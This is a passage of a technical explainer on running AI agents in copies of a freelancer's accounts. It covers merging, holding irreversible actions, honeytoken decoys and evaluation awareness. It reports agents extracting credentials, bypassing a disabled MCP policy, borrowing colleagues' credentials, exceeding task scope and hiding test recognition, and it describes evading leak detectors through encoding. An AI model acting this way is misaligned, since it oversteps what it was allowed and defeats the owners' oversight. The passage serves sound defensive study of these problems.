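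The researchers then tried to merge one pair of simultaneous pull requests from each of 747 projects, and were able to test 716 pairs. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. This doesn't prove that mixing products causes conflicts, because the two groups came from different projects, and those that use several products may be busier. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier dataset, AgenticFlict, in which 27.67% of agents' pull requests conflicted with the version of the project they were meant to be merged into.

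Many of the conflicts arose from deleting or creating files rather than from competing edits to the same lines. In 26.8% of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted the file and the other had changed it, and in 15.1% both had created the file with different contents. A similar conflict could occur in a mailbox if the agent deletes a draft that the freelancer has just revised.

These figures count only conflicts in the text. Xu and colleagues also distinguish conflicts where the merged program doesn't compile and conflicts where it compiles but behaves wrongly, but they measured neither. The rates don't transfer directly to a mailbox, where most records are unrelated, but they are more relevant to someone running several agents at once. Gray and colleagues calculated that when every copy can be updated freely, a tenfold increase in both copies and traffic causes a thousandfold increase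 in changes that need reconciling.

### Letting a model resolve the conflicts

A person can resolve each conflict, which takes time, or a model can try. For *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) collected 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 GitHub projects, along with the code the developers eventually chose. They asked models to resolve each conflict or leave it alone if the intention was unclear, and ignored differences in comments and formatting.

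The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the developers' code in 62.5% of Java conflicts and 52.6% of conflicts across languages. In the cross-language test, it left 5.3% unresolved and produced different code for the other 42.1%. Some of that code may have been just as good, so 52.6% is a minimum. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The tested models were also given at most 20 lines on either side of a conflict and couldn't open other files, run tests or ask anyone, all of which an agent could do.

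Schesch and Ernst argue that a wrong merge is worse than an unresolved one, because the developer may not notice it. If a wrong merge does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, they write, every model does more harm than good. Their figures support this for the cross-language test, if any code that differs from the developers' merge counts as wrong. On Java, Grok 4 is the one exception. It matched the developers in only 39.7% of conflicts but left 42.4% unresolved. A model that often declines can therefore be more useful than one that resolves more conflicts correctly.

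In the freelancer's account, a model could safely combine Maria's new phone number with her new job title, but it can't tell from the contact whether she is at 14 or 21 Harbour Road. It might find the answer in a recent email from her. If not, it should leave the live address in place and ask.

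## Emails, payments and other actions that leave the copy

Merging changes only the freelancer's own records. When the agent sends a reply inside the copy, the message just goes to the copy's Sent folder. Merging that folder into the live account would give her a record of a reply the client never received. Similarly, if the agent marked an invoice as paid in the copy, her books would show it as paid after the merge while the supplier was still waiting for the money.

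Her software therefore has to separate the outside effects from the merge and carry them out on the live account. After that it cannot control them, because the recipient may react. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who receives an offer that the sender later withdraws. The supplier may already have acted on the offer, and withdrawing it does not undo that.

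### What the freelancer can take back

Outside effects differ in how much anyone can do about them afterwards.

| Action | Remedy if it was wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a file with a client | Withdraw access before the client opens it | Can be undone |
| Moving a meeting | Move it back, although everyone has already had a notice | Can be offset |
| Paying the invoice | Ask the supplier for a refund, which may be slow or incomplete | Can be offset |
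| Sending a reply | Send a correction, which the client reads after the original | Final |

An action can change from one kind to another over time. Withdrawing access to the file achieves little once the client has downloaded it. A payment scheduled for tomorrow is easy to cancel tonight. Gmail's "undo send" button is no exception to the last row, because it only delays the message for a few seconds.

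The agent's software has to identify which kind of action it is dealing with, but it often has no way to look this up. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface for tools. MCP has an optional label for destructive tools, but when Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers, only 12.9% had a meaningful version of it, and 26% had no labels at all. No standard label covers how to reverse an action. Research has neglected the problem too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability. For now, somebody usually has to classify each tool by hand.

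### Holding an action or compensating for it

Software can hold an email, payment or other outside action until the work has passed its checks, or it can perform the action immediately and have another action ready to compensate for it.

The idea of compensation comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that it wouldn't tie up records and delay shorter transactions. Each step (T1, T2, T3 and so on) takes effect when it finishes, and each has a compensating transaction (C1, C2, C3 and so on). If T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1. This amends what the first three steps did but doesn't erase it, since other users may already have seen the results.

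*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Its software logs every tool call and looks up the call that reverses it, such as cancelling a flight after booking one. If a step fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backwards through the log, reversing earlier calls. On complex tasks, this was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and tokens than having a language model plan the recovery. But if the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A sent email can't be reversed, so the software would treat one of the freelancer's riskiest actions as harmless. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification.

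Compensation also depends on knowing whether the original action happened. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the bank answers. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the software can then pay again and risk paying twice, treat the payment as complete and risk leaving the invoice unpaid, or request a refund for a payment that may never have gone through. An idempotency key, a unique label attached to the payment, prevents the double payment by letting the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. To avoid the other two errors, the software needs a reliable way to find out what happened to the payment.

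*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this uncertainty. An agent could wait, query the service, continue with unrelated work, try to offset the earlier action or hand the task to a person. Two models worked through a total of 58 cases twice, once with only the available evidence and once with a planning program's advice as well. The evidence confirmed a safe completion in 9 cases without the advice and 30 with it, so nearly half the cases lacked one even with the advice. The planning program also had a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real bank would not supply, though it did not know which would occur.

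Holding an action avoids these difficulties until it is released. This suits the freelancer's replies, which can't be taken back once sent, and her payment, which the supplier would have to cooperate to refund. But the agent gets no real response while the action is on hold.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds outside effects and checks the whole task before releasing any. Cordon divides what the agent produces into three classes. Results are what the agent reads or derives, such as a message or a summary of it. Local changes are edits to files and settings, which Cordon makes in a shadow copy. Outside effects, such as messages and requests to other services, go into an outbox.

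Cordon also records which results contributed to which effects. For example, the agent might read a letter from the freelancer's doctor, summarise her week and use the summary in a reply that explains a delay to a client. Each step looks reasonable, and the reply may not repeat any phrase from the letter, so a filter that scans outgoing mail could miss the problem. Cordon's record, however, contains a path from the letter to the client.

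At the end, Cordon decides whether to commit the task T, which means making its local changes permanent and releasing its outside effects. The rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon can commit only if all three conditions on the right hold. The task must be valid under the current constraints Cₜ, which consist of the freelancer's intent, the authority she has given the agent and the system's policy. The outside effects E must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to restore the local writes W and deletions D. If any condition fails, Cordon discards the local changes and cancels the outside effects. If an action needs the freelancer's approval, Cordon holds it until she decides. Her approval covers only that action, for that recipient and for a limited time.

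The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as leaking a secret through a summary or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's own rules defined what counted as a violation, so the test doesn't show how Cordon would handle a kind of harm its designers had not considered. It is still good evidence that checking a whole task catches problems that separate checks miss.

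On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. On the risky tasks, approving every request raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Judging by the paper's figures, approval took only 12 or 13 seconds per task, but the freelancer might not look at her requests until the evening.

Cordon can't reverse an effect it has released, but it can record it for a later audit or compensating action. If it crashes while sending a message, it won't send the message again without evidence that the first attempt failed. It can't guarantee anything about tools whose effects it can't observe.

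### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding with compensation. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, although cancelling the hotel has a fee. It holds the email and reports to the agent's software that the message is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

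Before Atomix releases a held action, the surrounding software seals the group of actions that belong together, and nothing can join the group after that. This prevents the confirmation from going out while the agent is still adding a booking. Atomix then checks for unfinished earlier work on the same records. It numbers all work in order and gives each record a frontier, a number that rises as earlier work finishes. A group T with the number e(T) can proceed only when

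frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T read or may change

Suppose one agent is correcting the total on Maria Keller's invoice, in work numbered 5. Another agent has written her a reply that quotes the total, in work numbered 7. The reply has to wait until the invoice's frontier reaches 7, which can't happen before the correction is finished. If the total has changed by then, Atomix rejects the reply as out of date and the second agent tries again. As a last step, the owner can add a check, such as approving the reply herself.

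To test these rules, the researchers connected a workflow to a real mail and web endpoint and interrupted it in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and a last-minute veto. They tested each method on 500 valid emails, which should go out, and 500 invalid ones, which should not. Every method delivered all the valid emails, but the methods differed on the invalid ones.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
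|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods set up to hold emails | 0 |

Sagas did badly because no compensating action can recall an email. Restoring a checkpoint failed when the second attempt sent the message again. The zeros support holding emails back in general more than Atomix in particular, since two other methods did equally well once the researchers had set them up for email. Atomix needed 17 lines of code per tool for this, compared with 30 and 50 for the other two. The 300 emails from the wrongly classified tool are a bigger concern, because few tools come with usable labels.

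Atomix did recover from faults better than most methods. In a simulated shop where 30% of tool calls failed, it completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. Restoring checkpoints achieved 53%, which is not a meaningful difference in a test this small. The other six methods achieved 7% or less.

Atomix cannot release several final actions as a single unit. If the freelancer's batch includes a payment and an email announcing it, the email could go out and the payment then fail. Her software can avoid this by waiting for the bank's confirmation before it sends the email. Waiting doesn't help with two emails that make sense only together, however. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the outside services would have to let software prepare an action and confirm it later. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose that services offer agents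 interfaces of this sort. Hotels already do something similar with card payments when they reserve money on a guest's card and collect it later.

### Planarian

*Planarian* restores files and running programs from local checkpoints and uses compensating actions for remote services. It combines the two into a "statepoint", a moment to which it can return the agent's machine and the remote data together, so that they stay consistent.

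The prototype can reverse only database requests written in SQL. It routes each request through a proxy, which saves the old values, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To return to a statepoint, Planarian stops the agent's programs, undoes the database changes made since then, newest first, and restores the files and programs. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state, so it can try something different.

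Planarian refuses any request it can't reverse, so it would refuse to send the freelancer's replies. This is safe but leaves the job unfinished. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's part of the remote service. If the freelancer corrected a client's record after the agent had edited it, restoring the old values could erase her correction.

The researchers measured the slowdown by replaying recorded agent runs. Planarian added 1% to completion time on nine system-administration tasks, under 3% on 16 software-configuration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. Only the database tasks involved reversing remote changes. Saving a full snapshot each time added 20% on the system-administration tasks and 59% on the software-configuration tasks. Planarian's figures are low partly because, like DeltaBox, it saves state while the model is busy, so saving would add more to completion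 time with a faster model. The figures also don't include anything like a slow refund or a cancellation fee.

In a separate experiment, an agent played three video games and could return to an earlier statepoint after losing. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without statepoints, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Taking snapshots can affect a game's timing, so the researchers also tested an agent that took snapshots but couldn't go back. It scored between the other two, which suggests that part of the gain came from taking snapshots.

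The games are evidence that an agent can do better when it can retry from a good position and remember what went wrong, though the 15-fold gain came from one game and the gains in the other two were much smaller. We can learn little from them about compensating actions, because going back in a game only requires restoring local state. If an agent emails a real client and then returns to an earlier point, the client will still remember the email.

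### When the next step depends on a reply

Suppose the agent has to move Thursday's call with Maria, book a room for the new time and send the address to two other clients. It emails Maria to ask whether Friday at 10:00 would suit her. If the software holds this email until the end of the task, the agent can't finish, because Maria can't reply to an email she hasn't received. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same problem in negotiation, where an agent can't learn how the other side will react until it has made an offer.

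The simplest solution is for the agent to pause until the freelancer has approved the email and her software has sent it from the live account. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, can suspend a task in this way while work that doesn't depend on it continues. The application itself has to save the task's state if the task needs to survive a crash.

A long wait also makes the copy stale. In the earlier example of a task that depends on 50 records, a 24-hour wait for Maria's answer would raise the chance of a conflict above 99%. So the agent should continue in a new copy, with notes on what it asked and why.

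Another option is to guess the reply and work ahead. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model predicted an agent's next actions and started on them early, and the results were kept only if the predictions were right. Up to 55% of predictions were correct, and waiting time fell by up to 20%. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) extends this to predicting outside responses, which can include a user's answer, but rules out taking irreversible actions based on a guess. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) lets an agent plan its next step during the wait, but doesn't run a tool early when that would be unsafe.

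The freelancer's agent could prepare one branch in which Maria accepts and another in which she suggests 11:00, then keep the one that matches her answer. But this would save only a few minutes of work after a wait that might last a day. Guessing replies in advance is more useful when each one takes seconds and the agent needs many of them.

A guess can also cause harm if its results leave the branch. Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which one branch reserves a room and another sends out invitations that name it. The software then keeps the second branch and cancels the first, along with the reservation, so the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer booked.

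Splitting the task is usually better here, because no copy has to stay open while Maria decides. The agent first writes the question to Maria, and the freelancer approves it straight away so the wait for an answer starts early. Meanwhile, the agent tidies the mailbox and corrects the contacts in a copy, and the freelancer's software merges that work when it is ready. Once Maria answers, the agent starts a short second task in a new copy, where it moves the call and prepares the room booking and the two emails. The emails should go out only after the room is confirmed.

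Negotiations are harder to split, because every round needs another approval and perhaps another copy. Trofimov and Novikov note that some services offer a provisional first step, such as a price quote or a reservation that expires unless confirmed. The agent could place a temporary hold on a room before writing to Maria, but it has no similar substitute for her answer. If several rounds are likely, the freelancer could approve a range in advance, such as any free hour on Thursday or Friday, and let the agent write within it. She would then no longer see each email before it is sent, which she might accept for a meeting time but not for her fee.

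## Planting decoys in the agent's environment

The freelancer can review the agent's changes before she merges them, but an agent can misbehave without changing anything. It might read the letters from her doctor or try a password from an old file. Her software could log all of this, but few people would keep reading the logs. She can instead plant a decoy, which is a record or credential that nobody has a reason to use, and get an alert if anything uses it.

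### From fake patients to honeywords

The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a security mailing list that defenders could plant fake accounts and documents as well as fake computers, known as honeypots. Spitzner (2003) took up the idea at once in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, and Symantec (2003) published a fuller account that July. The main example in the Symantec article is a hospital that adds a medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No such patient exists, so no doctor needs the record, and an employee who opens it is probably browsing. According to the article, the employee may only be confused, so the hospital needs other evidence of intent.

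*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to stolen passwords. A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. A thief who steals these hashes can still hash millions of guesses and look for matches. Juels and Rivest proposed storing k hashes for each user and recommended k = 20. One hash comes from the real password, and the others come from decoys called honeywords.

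A separate, well-protected server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of each real password on the user's password list. If a user's real password is number 12 and someone logs in with number 5, the website sends "5" to the honeychecker, which raises the alarm. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets positions but no passwords.

Suppose the thief has recovered all 20 passwords and can't tell them apart. Any guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being the real one, so

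P(caught) = (k − 1)/k = 19/20 = 95%

The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

The 95% holds only if the decoys look as plausible as the real password. Juels and Rivest call a method ε-flat if even the best attacker picks the real password with a probability of at most ε, so the chance of catching a guess is at least 1 − ε. If the real password is a pet's name and the other 19 are random strings, ε is close to 1 and the honeywords catch almost nobody. The thief can also decline to guess, which leaves nothing to detect. This matters more with agents, because an agent that can finish its work without a password may never try one.

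### Three decoys for the freelancer

The most direct decoy is a fake credential. The freelancer could put a file in the working copy that appears to contain an old access token for her bank. The token gives no access to anything, and any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. Agents do try to obtain credentials in ordinary use. Elastic, a security software company, reviewed a session in which a Cursor agent tried to extract login tokens from a computer's password store before security controls blocked it.

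Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends Canarytokens, a free service that generates fake keys, files and links and notifies the owner when something uses one. Alerts about its fake Amazon keys can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so these alerts can come too late to prevent damage, and the agent still needs to be kept away from the live account.

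Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a decoy designed for agents, a fake MCP server whose tools appear to hand out credentials. The owner can set the alarm to go off when an agent connects to see what tools the server offers, or only when it calls one. Thinkst recommends waiting for a tool call if the owner already uses MCP, since this gives fewer false alarms. In one demonstration, a company policy had switched MCP off, but the agent wrote its own commands to reach the decoy server anyway.

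The second decoy is an out-of-scope file, such as an invented letter about a lawsuit in a folder unrelated to the task. Opening it is weaker evidence of misbehavior than using a credential, because agents read widely. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that even a well-behaved agent may read credential files while gathering context. Backup and search programs open files too. The freelancer would get fewer false alarms if her software reacted only when text from the letter appeared in an outgoing message.

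The third is a unique fake contact, which can show which copy leaked. Suppose she makes three copies of her address book in a week. Her software adds a different invented client to each, with an email address only she controls, and keeps a list of which address went into which copy. If an advertisement later arrives at the address from Tuesday's copy, that copy has leaked. The Symantec article describes the same trick with company email, where each executive's mailbox contains a different fake login.

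The address shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. It could have been the agent, the company running the model or someone who found an old snapshot. The address also works only if somebody writes to it, and a thief who wanted the contracts might never do that. An empty inbox therefore doesn't prove the copy is safe.

An agent that reformats every phone number will edit the fake contact as part of its job, so the alarm must go off only when the contact receives mail. Her software must also remove the contact before merging the copy into her real address book. Otherwise, she might send the contact a newsletter and set off the alarm herself.

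### Catching leaked credentials

Honeywords assume a thief who picks one password from a list. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, adapt the calculation to an agent that an attacker has tricked into leaking a credential. If the agent can see m real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

P(detected) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

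where β is the chance that the detector misses a decoy that has leaked. One real credential, 19 decoys and a perfect detector give 95%, as before. If something in the environment reveals which credential is real, the first factor collapses.

A stand-in has an advantage here because it should contain no working credentials for the live account. That makes m zero, so any credential the agent leaks is a decoy, and catching the leak depends only on whether the detector flags it.

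In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, a honeytoken detector, which searched the model's output for planted credentials, caught 30% of single-message attacks and raised no false alarms. An attacker can evade this kind of detector by asking for the secret in an encoded form, so that the planted text never appears. Chauhan and Revankar also wrote 50 artificial conversations in which secrets leaked a little at a time. The honeytoken detector caught 6% of those, compared with 90% for a monitor that kept a running estimate of how much had leaked. Their prototype did not inspect tool calls, which is where an agent would normally use a credential.

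These results concern detectors that read the agent's text. The freelancer's fake bank token raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with it, no matter how the token was encoded when it was sent out. But that login attempt may come days later or never.

### What decoys add to ordinary security

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether decoys stop an attacking agent or only detect it. The agent's goal was to export protected records from an imitation records service. The service had a deliberate flaw, a debugging page that revealed a real access key.

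In a first trial, Ghifiardi left the flaw open and placed decoys elsewhere on the service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never looked at a decoy. The trial had only one run for each type of decoy, but the result makes sense because an agent with a working route to its goal has no need to explore.

Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the agent was already looking. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions.

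| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the flaw prevented every export, so the decoy had none left to prevent. The decoy did add detection, because in 19 of 20 sessions the service cut off the attacker as soon as the attacker used the fake key. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but tried another key that the service did not recognise.

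Ghifiardi concludes that hardening, meaning ordinary fixes such as removing the leak, prevented the exports. That is true of this experiment, but the experiment could not have shown the decoy preventing any, because exports were already at zero without the decoy. The models were also small, and their instructions listed the relevant addresses. With only 20 attempts, the zeros are consistent with a true success rate as high as 16%.

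Decoys may prevent more when the owner doesn't know about the flaw. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) left real vulnerabilities open in web applications and added fake pages and credentials. When a visitor used one of these decoys or attacked a spot the defenders had predicted, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

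Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals have used, broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, its successful break-ins fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack worked, but only on the isolated copy. So the decoys helped to identify the attacker, and the copy contained the damage. The remaining risk is an attack that succeeds before the router identifies the attacker.

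The freelancer could use this arrangement for an agent that needs access to her live account. If the agent touched a decoy, her software could switch it to a copy of the account and let her see what it did next.

Ghifiardi's last experiment included an agent with a legitimate job. In one run, this agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page anyway, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. This was a single case with a small model, but it contradicts the usual assumption that an agent working properly won't touch a honeytoken. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, calls an agent touching one an "unambiguous indicator" that it has been compromised or has exceeded its scope. Tracebit, which sells decoys, acknowledges that a company's own approved agents will eventually set them off.

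### Why most alarms could be false

Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones if misbehaviour is rarer still. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this makes the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 misbehaves, a decoy catches 95% of those runs, and 0.1% of innocent runs touch it. In a million runs, 100 misbehave and the decoy catches 95 of them. Of the 999,900 innocent runs, about 1,000 also set off the alarm. That makes roughly 1,095 alarms, of which 95 are real. As a formula,

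P(misbehaved, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%

Even if the decoy caught every misbehaving run, this figure would still round to 9%. Reducing innocent touches has a much larger effect.

| Innocent runs that touch the decoy | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |
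| 0.001% | About 10 | 90% |

Nobody seems to have measured the rate of innocent touches in ordinary use, but some experiments suggest that 0.1% could be optimistic. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions off partway and had agents continue them in a simulation. In one scenario, the service rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid one sat in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 continuations, depending on the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in *Overeager Coding Agents* and found that the agents went beyond the task's scope in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. Both teams chose situations that tempt an agent to overstep, so rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

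It is also debatable whether these agents were innocent. An agent that borrows a colleague's credential to finish the job does so without permission. The resulting alarm is false if the freelancer only wants to detect hijacked or hostile agents, but real if she wants to detect any unauthorised use of a credential. Under the broader definition, misbehaviour is much more common than 1 in 10,000. If it occurred in 1 run in 100 and the other numbers stayed the same, 91% of alarms would be real. She should therefore decide what she wants to detect before she judges how reliable a decoy is.

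Even at 9%, the alarm is informative, because a run that sets it off has about a 1 in 12 chance of having misbehaved, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the average run. A company could investigate 1,095 runs far more easily than a million. If the freelancer starts one run a day, she can expect a false alarm about once every three years. An alarm isn't proof of misbehavior, and Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute suspension in the experiments. A pause is even easier to reverse when the agent is in a working copy, because none of its changes have reached the live account.

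Raising an alarm only after an agent touches two decoys would also cut false alarms. If the touches were independent, only one in a million innocent runs would touch both, and about 99% of double alarms would be real. They are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that searches every folder for a phone number could come across both decoys for the same innocent reason. Using different kinds of decoys, such as a file and a credential, would help, though an agent that reads a key and then tries it could still trigger both.

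### Making decoys believable

A generic decoy may be easy to spot. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a program that builds fake credentials from an organisation's own details, such as its web domain, service names and databases. A fake key for a payments company might include the name of its payment service, where an ordinary template would use "admin".

Weinberg scored 32 of these decoys and 32 template-based ones for believability on a scale from 0 to 1. The PHANTOM decoys averaged 0.778 and the template-based ones 0.576. Both kinds usually had the correct format, and the main difference was how well they fitted the organisation.

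PHANTOM's decoys scored 100% for "human acceptance", compared with 6.2% for the templates, but a set of rules judged them rather than people. The rules gave credit for the organisation-specific terms that PHANTOM inserts. The three scanners that tried to detect the decoys were also simulated. The study therefore shows that PHANTOM's decoys have the features Weinberg considers believable, but not that they would fool a person or an agent.

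Decoys are also harder to make believable to an agent that is looking for them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent recognised 97% of decoy systems when told to look for them, compared with 19% otherwise.

Where the freelancer puts the decoys may matter more than how realistic they look. The agent in Ghifiardi's first trial never saw the decoys, so more realistic ones would have made no difference. An innocent agent is also more likely to try a fake credential that looks like exactly what it needs, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did. So a token labelled as access to an old bank account is a better choice than one labelled as the current login for the mailbox the agent is tidying.

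### When everything in the copy is fake

Honeytokens seem to conflict with synthetic data. If all 800 contacts are invented, the agent has to use fake records to do its job, so an alarm on every fake record would go off constantly.

The conflict disappears if a decoy is defined as something the task gives the agent no reason to use. This fits the original definition of a honeytoken, which is something with no authorised use, whether or not it is fake. *Honeypots for AI Agents* similarly defines suspicious behaviour as touching credentials that were never part of the task. In an invented mailbox, the agent can edit the invented clients freely, but it has no reason to log in to an invented bank.

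This makes every decoy specific to a task. A fake invoice works as a decoy while the agent reformats phone numbers, but not while it checks for unpaid bills. The freelancer's software would need to choose decoys for each job and keep the list of them outside the copy, for the same reason Juels and Rivest put theirs on a separate server.

The boundary of a task is often unclear. An agent that can't find a client's phone number in the contacts might reasonably search old letters, including the decoy. Telling the agent where the boundary lies can help. Qu and colleagues ran 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. In a larger and more varied set of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

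A clear boundary also makes an alarm more meaningful, because an agent that crosses the boundary has less of an excuse. When Lim and Neo added an explicit ban on bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it sometimes.

Reduced copies have the opposite problem. If the freelancer's software has removed everything except ID numbers, phone numbers and countries, a bank token is the only thing in the copy that doesn't belong there, which could be conspicuous enough to make the agent suspect a test. She could add other irrelevant material around the token, but it should be invented so that she doesn't put back the personal data she just removed.

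## Whether agents can tell a copy from the real thing

Researchers have mainly used safety tests to study whether agents suspect they are being tested. They call this evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested rather than used. A model can recognise a test when asked, mention it unasked or behave differently because of it, and it may do some of these without the others.

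*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been in a test. The model recognised 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that its awareness had fallen.

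### When someone asks

The usual method is to show a model the record of a conversation or an agent's session and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and put up to five questions about each record to 12 models. A record's score is the share of answers that called it a test:

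P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 if the model answered "test" and 0 if it answered "real use". The researchers summarised these scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

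Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Asking may also make a model more suspicious. AUROC partly corrects for this, since a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change their order.

The choice of records also affects the result. In one comparison, all the models judged sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A study of whether models recognize tests can therefore partly measure whether they recognize writing styles.

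The wording of the question also affects whether a model calls a session a test. GPT-5.4 read sessions from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of professional work. Asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. Asked about the session's origin, it called more than 89% of the same sessions tests. Similarly, an agent working in a copy of a freelancer's mailbox could correctly recognise it as a copy and also correctly conclude that she needs the work done.

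### When nobody asks

Researchers measure how often a model brings up being tested without being asked by having another model search its reasoning and answers for such remarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often these remarks occur in safety tests and in ordinary traffic. The comparison is useful because some occur in ordinary traffic too. The measure gives only a lower bound on how often models are aware of a test, because a model may, as the report cautions, be aware without mentioning it. Outside researchers also miss some remarks because developers often show them only part of a model's reasoning, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

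A model's internal activity might also show whether it recognizes a test. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a network, to separate tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined had at least one layer where a probe did this with an AUROC above 0.7. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form text, so their success may not show that the model is aware of being tested.

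To check tools that read a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, researchers need to know when it has done so without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all of which they had built on the original model. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious features of the tests.

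The sign probably missed some cases in which the model recognised a test. With a prompt that reminded it of the rule, the model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but at most 0.2% of tasks in two tests of agents. Agent tasks may be harder to recognise as tests, but the original model had remarked on being evaluated in 13.5% of runs on one of those two.

### Whether behaviour changes

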